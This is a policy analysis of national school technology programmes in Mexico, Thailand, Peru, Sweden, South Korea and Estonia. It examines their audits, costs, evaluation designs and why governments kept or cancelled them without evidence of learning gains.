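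The Auditoría Superior de la Federación also examined spending in *Habilidades Digitales para Todos (HDT), Enciclomedia, Aula Base Telemática (ABT)*. In 2012 the ministry paid 1,032 million pesos to close the old Enciclomedia contracts. It had another 3,175 million pesos to replace the equipment, but cancelled the tender because the planned internet service did not reach enough schools to monitor the new classrooms. The new programme spent 488 of its 522 million pesos on consultants, studies and computing services, and sent nothing to the states for equipment.

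Some of that money was meant to pay for evidence. The ministry signed contracts for advice on two pilots to raise mathematics attainment, one in 400 primary schools and one in 500 secondary schools, and paid 16 million pesos for an evaluation of the programme's educational impact. A pilot in 400 primary schools, with half of them chosen by lottery as a comparison group, could have detected an effect of about 0.12 SD, or about 0.08 SD after adjusting for pupils' earlier scores. It would have been far more informative than the first pilots in Thailand or Turkey.

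The auditors found that the ministry had not required signatures or stamps from schools to confirm that the pilots had taken place or what they had found. It had awarded 22 of the contracts, worth 474 million pesos, without an open tender. The pilots may have taken place, but the ministry could not prove it, and the programme they were supposed to improve was about to end.

### Thailand's tablet auctions

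The inquiries in Thailand were much narrower. In 2013 the Office of the Basic Education Commission, which runs the state schools, held regional auctions to supply tablets to seventh-graders and teachers. The Bangkok Post reported that the winning company in Zone 3, which covers central and southern provinces, charged 2,908 baht each for 426,683 tablets, 0.4% below the official median price. In Zone 4 another company won with a price of 2,169 baht, almost 26% below the median.

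The Zone 3 order would have cost about 315 million baht less at the Zone 4 price. The Zone 3 winner offered to reduce its total by 900,000 baht, or about two baht per tablet.

The commission held an inquiry into its own auction and found no irregularities. The education minister, Chaturon Chaisaeng, cancelled the result anyway, under a rule that let the commission revoke a purchase that brought it no benefit. He said that the Zone 3 auction had been less competitive than the others and that a new one would follow a report by the Auditor-General. The company said it would not sue or bid again.

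The gap between the two zones was a quarter of the price of a tablet, which shows how much an ordinary auction could save. But both inquiries examined whether the bidding was fair, and a finding that the government had overpaid would not have shown whether the tablets were worth buying at 2,169 baht.

### What auditors could see

Researchers usually run trials in places where a technology has arrived. Cristia and colleagues, for example, left out the Peruvian regions where delivery had gone worst. Auditors look for equipment that never arrived, and they found the 11,177 undocumented Mexican classrooms and the 6,059 Turkish schools with whiteboards but no network, which a trial in well-equipped schools would have missed.

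Auditors can also examine a programme's future costs. If a trial in 2007 had shown that Enciclomedia did nothing for learning, the Mexican government would still have had contracts running to 2011, and would have had to pay, renegotiate or go to court. Anyone could have found these obligations by reading the contracts, but a randomised trial among schools would not have revealed them.

Performance audits are limited because they mostly compare a ministry's results with the targets it set itself. If Mexico had connected all 155,000 classrooms, the auditors would have had to record that target as met, even if no pupil had learned anything from it. Auditors can point out that a programme has no measure of learning, as they did with Enciclomedia, but they cannot supply the missing estimate. The Mexican deputies concluded that administrative irregularities had reduced the programme's academic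 impact, but nobody had measured that impact, so they could not know whether it had fallen.

### Cost per pupil

Peru's laptops cost about $200 each, or $40 per pupil per year if they lasted five years. The laptop alone would then take up about 9% of public spending per primary pupil, which was $461 in 2009. Five years is a reasonable guess, since the laptops arrived around 2009 and the number of laptops in the schools that won the lottery began to fall in 2014. If they had lasted only three years, the share would have been over 14%.

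Training, repairs and electricity cost extra. Warschauer and Ames cite an estimate of $75 a year for a complete programme, which is 16% of Peru's spending per pupil. Uruguay's $100 a year would have been 22%. Peru spent less than that because it provided less, so its results are those of a cheaper programme.

Whiteboards are not obviously cheaper. Mexico's whiteboard set for a classroom, including a computer and projector, cost about $5,000. That is also $40 per pupil per year when spread over five years and 25 pupils.

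The opportunity cost of a programme is what the same money would have achieved in its best alternative use. Peru spent about $180 million on some 902,000 laptops, so forgoing even a modestly effective alternative would have been a large loss. Two trials in Indian cities suggest what alternatives were available. Abhijit Banerjee, Shawn Cole, Esther Duflo and Leigh Linden published them in 2007, and the main results were already known when Peru was ordering its laptops. In the first, schools hired young local women to teach basic reading and arithmetic to children who had fallen behind. In the second, pairs of fourth-graders shared a computer for two hours a week and played mathematics games that adjusted to their level. The cost of the computer sessions includes the computers, spread over five years.

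| Programme | Cost per pupil per year | Gain in test scores | Cost of each 0.10 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, laptop for every pupil | $40, laptop only | No effect found; at most 0.05 SD in mathematics | At least $80 |
| India, shared computers with mathematics games | About $15 | 0.47 SD in mathematics | About $3 |
| India, assistants for children who had fallen behind | About $2.25 | 0.28 SD | Less than $1 |

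The laptop figure in the last column is generous because it uses the largest gain consistent with the ten-year trial's results and counts only one year's cost.

The Indian figures need several corrections before a Peruvian minister could use them. The assistants earned very low wages, but even if they had cost ten times as much in Peru, each 0.10 SD gain would have cost about $8, a tenth of the minimum for laptops. The gains had also faded to about 0.10 SD one year after the programmes ended. The Indian children were in city schools, where an assistant or a computer room can serve many pupils, while Peru's laptops went first to small rural schools. A set of 30 laptops shared by 300 pupils would cost $4 per pupil per year. In a village school with 40 pupils, a set of 20 would cost $20 per pupil per year, half the cost of giving every child a laptop.

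None of these corrections closes the gap, but the last column counts only test scores. Lessons from an assistant don't meet the aim of a government that mainly wants poor children to have a computer, as Uruguay's did. For that government, the relevant comparison is between a laptop for each child and a shared computer room. Pupils given laptops in Peru learned to use the programme's own machine, but it is unclear whether they learned to use an ordinary PC. The trial did not test whether they would have learned as much from a few hours a week in a shared room.

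## Why programmes continued without evidence that they worked

Peru's government had bought most of its laptops by the time economists published the first full results of the trial. English ministers got results sooner, and some governments never got any. In the table, a controlled result is a published estimate of the technology's effect on attainment, based on a comparison with pupils or schools that had less of it or none.

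| Programme | National commitment | First controlled result | Supplied by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, whiteboards | November 2003 to January 2004 | April 2005: a small gain that had gone a year later | At least one board in about 94% of primary schools by July 2005 |
| Peru, laptops | 2008, after an order for more than 270,000 in 2007 | 2012: no effect | Most of the eventual 902,000 |
| Uruguay, laptops | December 2006 | 2011: gains, from 27 schools with laptops; 2014: no effect, from exact delivery dates | Every state primary school, since 2009 |
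| Mexico, Enciclomedia | August 2003 | 2006, but inconclusive | 145,377 classrooms |
| Thailand, tablets | 2011 | None before the cancellation in 2014 | More than a million tablets |
| Turkey, tablets and whiteboards | April 2011 for tablets | None published by the government | About 1.4 million tablets by May 2017; 432,288 whiteboards by 2019 |

Some delay is unavoidable, and Peru's first trial took about three years from delivery to publication. But the ministry could have held the lottery a year earlier, for the laptops it sent to about 500 schools in 2008. By comparing those schools with 500 still waiting, it could have detected a gain of about 0.12 standard deviations, even allowing for the large differences between schools in rural Peru. The result would have come too late for the 270,000 laptops already on order, but in time to influence some later orders.

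A slow trial explains why a government has no evidence in the second year of a programme, but not why Turkey's government had none in the tenth, or why a programme carries on after a disappointing result. Thailand's government did cancel its programme, but a later government brought it back.

### Thailand's tablets, cancelled and revived

On 15 June 2011, 18 days before the election, the Puea Thai party's chief economic strategist promised Android tablets at about 5,000 baht each to between 800,000 and a million middle-school pupils, according to a newspaper article at the time by David Lyman, chairman of the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. Weeks after the party won, a policymaker in line for a ministry said the party would deliver the first 800,000 in May 2012 for 4 billion baht, according to Tech Wire Asia's *New Thai govt embarks on free WiFi and tablets for schools program*. The price was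 still 5,000 baht each, but the tablets were now for primary pupils. He also said the project could succeed only if schools had broadband and WiFi.

The government bought the first tablets directly from a Chinese supplier, then switched to auctions for the second phase, Bangkok Post's *Govt moves to e-auctions for tablets* reported. This phase was to provide 1.63 million tablets for 4.61 billion baht. Another Chinese company, Shenzhen Yitoa, won contracts for 800,000 of them, missed its deadline in December 2013 and gave the contracts up. It blamed a shortage of memory chips after a factory fire. An official at the commission that runs the state schools pointed out that the fire had happened three weeks before the contracts were due to be signed. According to Bangkok Post's *New auction after deal falls through*, he also admitted that changes to the tender terms had favoured certain bidders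 and delayed the project by a year.

The army seized power in May 2014, and the junta scrapped the programme within a month. Bangkok Post's *Tablet project scrapped* reports the reasons given by Admiral Narong Pipattanasai, who chaired the meeting. He said pupils did not need a tablet each because they used them for only one or two hours a day. He also said that the small screens would harm their eyes in the long run, that cheap machines that lasted three years were not worth repairing, and that children should learn from teachers.

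None of these reasons concerned what pupils had learned. The government had started the programme without evidence about learning, and the junta had no test results to cite when it ended the programme, because the university pilot had not measured achievement and the national survey had collected opinions. The argument about hours of use was a reasonable case for sharing tablets. The claim about eyesight was weaker, since the pilot's researchers had not blamed the tablets for pupils' sore eyes.

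The cancellation was also partial. The junta halted an order for 402,889 tablets for seventh-graders and their teachers in the north and northeast, but about 424,000 tablets for seventh-graders and teachers elsewhere went ahead. The junta also let the order for first-graders nationwide proceed, to avoid trouble with suppliers who already had contracts. Officials had to explain the decision to the affected schools, and Kamol Rodklai, deputy head of the schools commission, told the Bangkok Post that pupils would hear "they will get something new which is much better."

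Under the new "smart classroom" plan, each school would get one room with WiFi, an electronic board, notebook computers and 20, 40 or 50 tablets, depending on its size, at a cost of 300,000, 400,000 or 600,000 baht. The plan used the 7 billion baht left over from the tablet programme and would cover about 20,000 schools. Kamol expected to pay 8,500 baht for each new tablet, roughly three to four times the price in the 2013 auctions. At that price, tablets would make up 57% to 85% of the cost of each room. He admitted to the Bangkok Post that lesson content and teacher training had been the two big obstacles in the old programme. The ministry gave itself three months to provide digital content for all twelve grades and left training to the tablet suppliers.

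The smart classroom plan met the junta's objection that pupils did not need their own tablets, but it had no more evidence behind it than the old plan and again committed most of the money to hardware before the content existed. The schools commission later ordered 30,815 schools to recover more than a million tablets from pupils and use them as classroom equipment.

In 2023, nine years after the coup, Puea Thai was back in government at the head of a coalition, and the education minister, Permpoon Chidchob, announced a tablet for every pupil and teacher to promote equal opportunity and cut families' expenses. He did not yet know what it would cost. In Bangkok Post's *'One student, one tablet' resurfaces*, Sirikanya Tansakun, deputy leader of the opposition Move Forward party, asked whether teachers had the skills to use tablets and warned that a misstep would leave the country with electronic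 waste. The newspaper's reports also mentioned the national survey of the first programme. Besides satisfied teachers and faulty devices, the survey had recorded antisocial behaviour and worsening handwriting, though neither finding came from a comparison with pupils who had no tablets.

This time the ministry rented the devices. Bangkok Post's *Govt committed to student tablet plan* reported a first budget of 13 billion baht, cut from 16 billion, for 600,000 devices over five years. That is about 21,700 baht per device, seven to ten times the price of a tablet in 2013, although the rent includes an internet connection and the devices are probably better. The Nation's *A 29-billion-baht budget was approved to distribute tablets and laptops to students* (2025) reported that the cabinet approved another 29.8 billion baht in January 2025 for 2026–31. The new programme began with grades 10 to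 12, so it avoided the objection that six-year-olds were too young. The ministry could have compared pupils who received devices in the first year with some of the 1.2 million due to receive them in the second, but it announced no such study.

### Causes of persistence

Election promises are a well-documented cause of haste. In Thailand and Uruguay, politicians set the delivery dates before any pilot results were available. Turkey's government announced its tablets two months before a general election, which suggests a motive but does not prove one. Promises explain less about why the programmes continued, since Uruguay's went on under the next president and Turkey's has lasted through several elections.

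Contracts did more to keep programmes going. The Thai junta had no loyalty to Puea Thai's promise, but it completed purchases to avoid disputes with suppliers. Mexico's new government kept paying for the Enciclomedia leases it had inherited. Officials in both countries recorded the obligation as a reason for spending.

The habit of counting equipment as success is equally well documented, especially in Turkey and Mexico. It is harder to show that these counts caused ministers to continue the programmes. They probably contributed because a ministry that sets targets only for deliveries cannot miss a target for learning. A late delivery leads to a new tender, as it did in Thailand in 2014, without anyone having to ask whether the tablets are useful.

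In Peru, Uruguay and England, governments or schools also removed the comparison that researchers needed by equipping schools that had not received the technology. Researchers could measure Peru's ten-year result only because the lottery had also covered schools outside the first study. Nothing suggests that anyone equipped the remaining schools to avoid an unwelcome result. Officials who supply schools that missed out are usually trying to be fair to them.

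When results were flat, supporters and some researchers said that teachers needed more time or more training. That was plausible in London after one year, but unless someone says how much time is needed, no result can count against the programme. Trials in Peru and Colombia tested versions of this explanation and found no gain from either longer use or longer training. The Peruvian result came long after the money had been spent. In a 2026 summary, Cueto and colleagues still attribute the problem to a lack of effective use, and hope for better ways of building technology into ordinary lessons, possibly with the help of AI. That research is sensible, but it would be a poor reason to buy more devices before it is done.

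There is only partial evidence that governments restated their programmes' aims. Thailand's first programme was meant to raise standards and narrow the gap between rich and poor pupils. In 2023 the minister spoke of equal opportunity and lower family expenses, which a government can achieve simply by handing out the devices. Only the emphasis changed, since equality was always among the aims. A related digital-skills project is a clearer example. The cabinet approved 4.2 billion baht for it in January 2025. About 17 months later a review committee added AI literacy and scores in PISA 2029, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, to the project's aims, according to Thairath's *Ministry of Education Decides to Review and Modify Digital Skill/Credit Portfolio Project* (2026). The committee also cancelled the old tender terms and proposed assessing the ministry's existing learning platform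 before paying for another, a more cautious approach than the tablet programmes received. Uruguay does not fit the pattern, because inclusion was its main aim from the start.

Suppliers gain from these programmes. Bangkok Post's *IT companies support ministry's tablet initiative in schools* reports that managers at Acer and at Com7, an electronics chain, welcomed the revival of the Thai programme. The US government's International Trade Administration told American exporters that the rental scheme was a promising opportunity with a budget of about $800 million. In June 2025 the Thai government suspended tenders for cloud services and a learning platform after an anti-corruption group complained that the specifications seemed to suit a single provider (The Nation's *Thai Government Halts 41 Billion Baht Education Tech Bids Over Transparency Fears* (2025)). These tenders did not include the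 tablets.

Such reports show that companies had an interest, and the 2014 admission about tender terms is evidence of influence over who got a contract. But they do not show that suppliers persuaded the government to continue. Some of the companies' advice was sensible. Acer's marketing director said that the ministry should decide which skills it wanted to teach before choosing devices, and a manager at Com7 wanted poor pupils to come first if money was short.

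Staff turnover is the explanation with the least evidence. Thailand had at least three education ministers between late 2011 and 2013, and each new one inherited purchases already under way. Officials who move on plausibly take their memory of a pilot with them, but the inquiries and audits of these programmes do not document this. New people also end programmes. Thailand cancelled its tablets, and Mexico cancelled the secondary-school version of Enciclomedia, soon after a change of government.

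### Sweden's return to printed textbooks

Sweden's reversal is a useful check on these explanations because its government moved against the devices and said that research supported the decision. Swedish municipalities pay for a laptop or tablet that each pupil may take home. The aim was for every child to develop digital skills, whatever their family's income.

In 2022 the national schools agency, Skolverket, proposed a new digital strategy for 2023–27, and the government asked universities and others for comments. Linnéuniversitetet (2023) called the proposal a big step forward from the previous strategy, with clearer language and goals. *Yttrande över Statens skolverks förslag till nationell digitaliseringsstrategi för skolväsendet 2023–2027* (Thorell, Klingberg and colleagues, 2023), the reply from the Karolinska Institute, a medical university, advised the government to reject it. The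 institute objected that Skolverket predicted better teaching, more equality and a stronger labour market without citing any research, and had referred to a blog post instead. It asked for quantitative studies of how such measures affected learning, and wanted schools to return to printed textbooks and teachers' knowledge of their subjects.

The criticism of Skolverket was fair. The evidence they offered against screens was a mixture, and much of it did not concern school programmes:

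- In one experiment, university students who kept their laptops open during a lecture did 30% worse on questions about it than students who had to close theirs. The professors argued that younger children, who have less self-control, would suffer more. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.
- Comparisons of the same text on paper and on a screen find that people understand and remember it better on paper. The professors put the loss at 36%, or about two years of reading development in the middle years of primary school. One of the reviews they cite, by Pablo Delgado and colleagues (2018), estimated the average disadvantage at about 0.21 SD, which it compared to two-thirds of a year's growth in primary school. These experiments mostly measure comprehension after one sitting, so neither figure says how much a pupil loses over a year of lessons with a laptop.
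- An OECD report of 2015 found lower PISA scores among pupils who used computers heavily at school. Schools may give more computer time to pupils who are already struggling, and a correlation cannot separate that from harm.
- An earlier version of the Swedish laptop study by Hall, Lundin and Sibbmark found worse results in mathematics, and fewer pupils going on to academic courses, only among pupils whose parents had little education.

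The last study is by far the most relevant because it measured the effects of one-to-one programmes in Swedish schools. It supports concern about disadvantaged pupils, but average scores did not change, so it gives no reason to expect that removing laptops would raise average scores across the country. Thorell and colleagues were more careful than some of the politicians who followed them. They noted that certain digital teaching materials improve learning and that digital tools can help pupils with special needs, and they asked the state to work with researchers and companies to develop and test such materials.

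They also objected to the way many schools had dropped textbooks altogether and sent pupils to find information on the internet, which takes time and exposes them to errors. A school can correct that by buying textbooks, whether or not it keeps the laptops.

Sweden's centre-right government has favoured books over screens since 2023. ABC News' *A digital reckoning against smartphones in schools has spread to Sweden* (2026) reports that it set aside 555 million kronor for textbooks and teachers' guides in 2026, and describes falling reading levels as the trigger. In PISA 2022, 24.3% of Swedish pupils did not reach the basic level in reading. In PISA 2025, published in September 2026, about a third did not. The day after publication, the education minister, Simona Mohamsson, blamed screens and announced that schools should withdraw pupils' personal laptops and tablets. Nasz Dziennik's *Szwecja*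 (2026) reports that she also proposed an hour of reading every school day and a textbook in every subject, and that parties in parliament were to discuss the plans.

The PISA results do not support that conclusion. The share of weak readers was 18% in 2018, when personal laptops were already common, and it rose fastest while the government was trying to reduce screen time. That rise does not show that the new policy failed either, because the 15-year-olds tested in 2025 had spent most of their schooling under the old one and had also lived through a pandemic and the spread of smartphones. The 2018 figure is also doubtful because Sweden left out about 11% of eligible pupils that year, more than twice the usual limit, and many of them would probably have scored badly.

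A press release, Regeringskansliet's *Försämrade Pisa-resultat visar att regeringens skolsatsningar är nödvändiga* (2026), presented the fall in PISA scores as proof that the government's reforms were necessary. If scores had risen, the government could have called that proof too. The government's other evidence was also a trend. Three months earlier, Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen genomför reformer för att förbättra elevers läsförmåga och läsning i skolan* (2026) had cited a Skolverket report that pupils read much less in school in 2021 than in 2011. Less reading may well have hurt their results, and laptops may have displaced some of it, but the trend alone doesn't show how much was due to the laptops.

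### How officials respond to evidence

Perhaps officials would have acted differently if good studies had reached them in time. Three experiments bear on this, though none concerned school technology.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of impact evaluations. They valued large studies more than small ones and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. In another, the economists invited randomly chosen mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. More than a year later, municipalities whose mayors had been invited were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Some municipalities had therefore not been using the letters because their mayors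 did not know about the research.

A tax letter is an easy case for acting on evidence because it costs little, brings in money and has no supplier or ruling party behind it. The mayors were also told about a policy that worked and that they could start using, whereas Peru's ministry learned in 2012 that technology it had already bought was not working.

Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos (2024) studied whether governments act on evidence they already have. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a specialist unit, testing changes to letters and other messages to residents. The cities later adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which versions they adopted. The best predictor was whether the city had tested a change to a message it was already sending.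 Cities kept 67% of those changes, but only 12% of the messages they had created for the trial. The economists' main explanation is inertia, because better wording is easy to add to a letter that already goes out every month, while a new letter needs somebody to take charge of it.

These cities had volunteered to run trials, so they were probably more interested in evidence than most governments. If inertia matters even there, it probably matters more in a ministry that already has a million tablets, a help desk and a budget line. There it would favour continuing the programme, because stopping is a change that someone has to take charge of. This last point is an inference, since the study looked only at whether cities adopted improvements.

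Officials may also give bad news less weight than good news. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville showed study results to officials and other professionals at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The participants changed their minds more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse, and they paid too little attention to the margin of error. An official who reacted this way would give the small gain in the first year of England's whiteboard pilot more weight than the null result that followed. Nobody has run such an experiment on a decision to end a large programme, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

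### Reasons to continue, and governments that stopped

Continuing without evidence of learning gains was sometimes defensible, especially in Uruguay, where equal access was the main goal. Voters may reasonably want the state to provide computers as it provides libraries, without checking each year whether test scores have risen. But a government that defends a programme this way must measure access, including whether poor children's computers still work and connect to the internet, and be open about what it is paying for.

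A second defence concerns costs already incurred. In 2012, Peru had already paid for its laptops and had to decide whether to keep repairing and using them, which costs far less than buying them. A trial that finds no benefit is a strong reason not to order more laptops but only a weak reason to stop using those already in schools. Peru seems to have taken roughly this course, since it did not fully replace the laptops that broke or disappeared.

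Some governments stopped their programmes more deliberately. Besides the Thai and Mexican cancellations, South Korea's parliament stripped AI textbooks of official textbook status in 2025, within months of their introduction. The Los Angeles school district has said it will ban screens until second grade and audit all its education technology contracts. Budgets, politics, complaints about the hardware and worries about screen time influenced these decisions more than any estimate of what pupils had learned.

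The Thai schools commission came closer to acting on research when, as it recalled the tablets, it also dropped a plan to spend 1.2 billion baht on computer rooms. An official told the Bangkok Post that a study had found such rooms not worth the money. He cited the finding that pupils used them for only an hour a day, which was also a measure of usage. By then the commission had been building computer rooms for more than ten years and had spent over 10 billion baht on them in more than 20,000 schools.

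## National AI programmes in schools: South Korea, Estonia and others

The governments of Thailand and Peru bought devices and left most of the teaching material for later, whereas South Korea's education ministry built its programme around software. In January 2023 it announced that "AI digital textbooks" would enter schools in 2025. It published the details that June in *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안* (2023). Each textbook is an online course that a private publisher sells by subscription. As a pupil works through exercises, the software records her answers and the time she takes, estimates which topics she has not understood, and offers easier or harder material. An AI tutor answers her questions, and her teacher and parents can follow her progress on a dashboard.

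The ministry started from the 1984 argument of Benjamin Bloom, a US educational psychologist, that one-to-one tuition is the most effective kind of teaching. No school system can give every child a tutor, but the ministry hoped that software could come close, reducing families' spending on private lessons and narrowing the gap between richer and poorer pupils. In one of the ministry's mock-up dashboards, a third-grader reads that she gets 55% of two-digit subtractions right and will reach 80% once she understands borrowing. The ministry made up those numbers as an illustration, but a real forecast needs data from pupils who have already used the software.

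The first textbooks covered mathematics, English and computing in grades 3, 4, 7 and 10, plus Korean for pupils with special needs. Most other academic subjects were to follow by 2028.

### Promised tests

The ministry had earlier tested ordinary digital textbooks in 296 schools from 2014 to 2017 and checked their effects, then supplied them generally from 2018. In 2022 only 13.1% of pupils in grades 3 to 6, 15.2% in middle schools and 8.7% in high schools opened them. The ministry said this was because the digital books differed too little from the printed ones and gave every pupil the same content.

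South Korea's education ministry planned to review the AI textbooks in schools for about six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Teachers from several hundred schools would check that the software was stable and usable in lessons. After the launch, researchers would analyse the data each year, and others would follow pupils for three, five and ten years. But the plan did not include a comparison group, so even if it had run on schedule, the ministry might have learned how pupils used the textbooks but not whether the textbooks helped them.

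Hayeon Kim and Cristian Aedo described a more ambitious plan in the World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms*. Selected schools would try prototypes before the full introduction, and the ministry would use rigorous methods to measure the effect on learning. Kim and Aedo called the evaluation "quasi-experimental", meaning that it would compare groups without assigning them at random.

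South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, published its findings on 17 December 2025. According to Asia Economy's *Board of Audit and Inspection*, the ministry made the decision in seven internal meetings. It held 22 public and professional meetings in the first half of 2023 but did not use them to ask pupils, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the textbooks, or whether to make them compulsory. It invited publishers to submit textbooks in August 2023 but did not give them key technical specifications until December, and some then had to redesign their systems.

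The auditors also found that the ministry had run no pilot. Some accounts mention one because the ministry held what it called a "pilot operation". Asia Economy's *AI Textbook Pilot Operation Date Changed Three Times* reports that the ministry wrote to publishers on 20 January 2025 that teachers would try the textbooks from 22 January to 21 February. Publishers were still applying to take part on the first day. The trial was meant to check that the software ran normally and to suggest improvements. The ministry had cut six months of review to one, just before the textbooks went on sale to schools, and that month could not have shown whether the textbooks improved learning.

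In October 2024 the heads of the provincial education offices, who would have to pay for the subscriptions, wrote to ask the ministry to slow down the rollout (Asia Economy's *Lee Ju-ho "Plan to Prepare AI Digital Textbook Curriculum Adjustment Proposal After 2026"* covers the minister's reply). Ko Min-jung, an opposition member of parliament, wanted schools to choose freely and the government to decide only after verified pilot projects, which she accused it of blocking (Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education*).

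The ministry made concessions, dropping the textbooks for Korean and home economics and postponing those for science and social studies to 2027, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). It also allocated about $740 million for 2024–26 to prepare teachers, far more than most of the laptop programmes had spent on training.

### Use in the first term

In October 2023 the ministry told publishers that every school would have to adopt the textbooks, and that was still the plan in November 2024. Parliament then passed a bill to remove their status as textbooks, but the acting president vetoed it. In January 2025, two months before the launch, the ministry let schools decide whether to adopt them that year. About 30% did.

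The auditors examined those schools' log-in records from March to the end of May. On average, 8.1% of pupils used the textbooks on more than ten days, and 60% never logged in. Among first-year high school pupils, 72.8% never opened the English textbook. The period had about 60 school days, so the 8.1% includes pupils who used the textbooks less than once a week.

These figures are worse than they look because the adopting schools had volunteered. If those schools were of average size, 40% of pupils in 30% of schools is about 12% of all pupils in those grades. After two years of development, the new textbooks would then have reached about the same share of pupils as the digital textbooks they replaced. The ministry recorded a range of 8.7% to 15.2% for the old textbooks in 2022, although the two counts may cover different lengths of time.

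In July the auditors surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers at participating schools. Of these, 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped, and in high schools only 5.4% were still using them. The most common reason, given by 53% of those who weren't using them, was that the textbooks were just digital copies of the printed books with little added benefit. In 2023 the ministry had identified the same weakness in the earlier digital textbooks.

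The Korea Textbook Association and the publishers released their own survey three days before parliament's final vote. More than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful, according to Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025). Both surveys can be right, because teachers who see no benefit stop using the textbook and those who carry on are mostly satisfied. If three-quarters of the 14.5% who continued were satisfied, they would make up about 11% of all the teachers the auditors surveyed.

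The software may not be solely to blame, because schools had very little notice of the law's requirements and the government that had promoted the textbooks was collapsing after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024. But the textbooks also had faults. Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* lists software glitches, factual errors and heavier workloads for teachers.

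None of this shows whether pupils who used the textbooks regularly learned more, and by then no evaluation of the whole programme could have shown this either. If the 8.1% who used them on more than ten days gained 0.10 SD and nobody else gained anything, the average gain across adopting schools would be about 0.008 SD. Under the assumptions used earlier for trials, detecting that would take nearly 90,000 schools, several times as many as South Korea has. A trial could have worked only in schools where someone made sure that lessons used the software.

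The ministry had enough schools for such a trial, since it planned to have about 700 "digital leading schools" by 2024. If a lottery had given the textbooks to half of them in March 2025, with the rest waiting a year, researchers could have reliably detected a gain of about 0.09 standard deviations. The trial would have delayed the national launch by at least a year.

### Fees, the law and the courts

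The estimated subscription fees were 336.1 billion won for 2025, 542.1 billion for 2026, 863.4 billion for 2027 and 1,073.2 billion for 2028. The ministry told the provincial education offices, without consulting them first, that it wanted them to pay the fees from their general grants. With about 400,000 pupils in each grade, the 2025 estimate is about 210,000 won ($150) per pupil, for a few subjects and without a device. That is about 50% more than Uruguay spent per child on its whole laptop programme, though wages are lower in Uruguay.

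The four years add up to 2.8 trillion won. In 2024 parliament's research service had estimated the total at between 1.93 and 6.62 trillion won, according to Hong (2026), *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds*. A range that wide suggests nobody knew how much the ministry was committing the provinces to pay. The auditors counted another 1.41 trillion won of public spending on preparations between 2023 and 2025.

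On 4 August 2025 parliament removed the textbooks' official status for good, making them optional teaching material. Schools lost the basis for funding their subscriptions, and a computing teacher told the Korea Herald that it was now almost impossible to use the textbooks in class (Choi, 2025, *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*). The ruling Democratic Party passed the law alone, four months before the auditors reported. Parliament had asked for the audit in February, so it could have waited for the findings. Like the Thai junta in 2014, parliament had no estimate of what pupils had learned.

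The auditors issued six cautions, a mild outcome for a programme of this size. They asked the minister to pilot any new type of textbook, set technical standards before inviting publishers to apply, and consult the provinces on costs.

Publishers had invested an estimated 800 billion won, and they say they did so because the government had told them every school would be a customer. That complaint is reasonable, since the ministry had told them exactly that in October 2023. Their main legal actions have so far brought them nothing:

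- Several publishers sued in April 2025 over the switch to voluntary adoption. On 23 July 2026 a Seoul court dismissed the case without ruling on its merits, and the publishers said they might appeal, as 이데일리's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"* (2026) reports.
- In November 2025 they filed a constitutional complaint against the new law. Hong expects no ruling for at least two years.
- In June 2026 more than ten of them claimed 200 billion won in damages from the ministry.

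Several of the companies have cut staff, and Woongjin Thinkbig has left the business. 박 (2026), in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, reports that Visang Education spent 37% less on research in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, and i-Scream Media 66% less, although sales and profits rose at both. Research spending would have fallen somewhat anyway once the textbooks were finished. The industry complains that the government has announced no new policy to support it since 2023.

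South Korea's subscription model shifted the loss from the government to publishers. When Thailand cancelled its tablet programme, the state was left with more than a million tablets. South Korea's government could stop paying fees, but publishers had relied on its assurances when they developed the product, and the courts may still make it pay part of their costs.

The ministry hasn't given up on AI and is running 2,090 "AI and digital leading schools" in 2026 (황, 2026, *최은옥 차관, 디지털미디어고 방문…AI 교육 현장 목소리 듣는다*), about three times the number planned for 2024. In August it announced that teachers would write textbooks for 16 subjects about AI, for use from March 2028 (교육부, 2026, *인공지능(AI) 교과, 교원이 주도하여 교육자료부터 인정교과서까지 만든다*). Teachers have already been giving many of these lessons with materials they made themselves.

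On 6 December 2026 the ministry announced that university students would get free access to paid AI services from March 2027. The Korea Times' *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services* (2026) puts the subscription funding at 20 billion won. If a subscription costs 30,000 won a month, that would pay for about 55,000 students for a year, a small fraction of the country's university students. The ministry will have to choose who gets a subscription, and a lottery would let it compare similar students with and without access.

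### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's government announced AI Leap in February 2025. The name recalls Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the 1990s. From September 2025, AI Leap offered AI tools to about 20,000 upper-secondary students, and in early 2026 it added a learning app. Such apps can be set to answer with questions and hints, whereas a general chatbot will usually write a student's essay if asked.

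The programme has more evaluation built in than South Korea's, but the government did not always wait for the results. Researchers were due to report on a trial in 2026, and the government committed to expanding the programme that autumn before they had done so. It was stricter with primary schools, which must wait for an impact study. This is the clearest case among these programmes of a government making supply depend on evidence, though it is also the easier decision because few parents are demanding chatbots for young children.

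Estonia's government had an argument for moving quickly with older students that Peru's did not have. Many Estonian teenagers were already using free chatbots without guidance, whereas few children in rural Peru would have had a laptop without Peru's programme. Estonia's programme could therefore do some good just by improving on unsupervised use. But its effect is also harder to measure, because students outside the programme are using similar tools.

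A student who uses a chatbot may hand in better homework and still know less, so researchers have to measure how well students do later without the tool.

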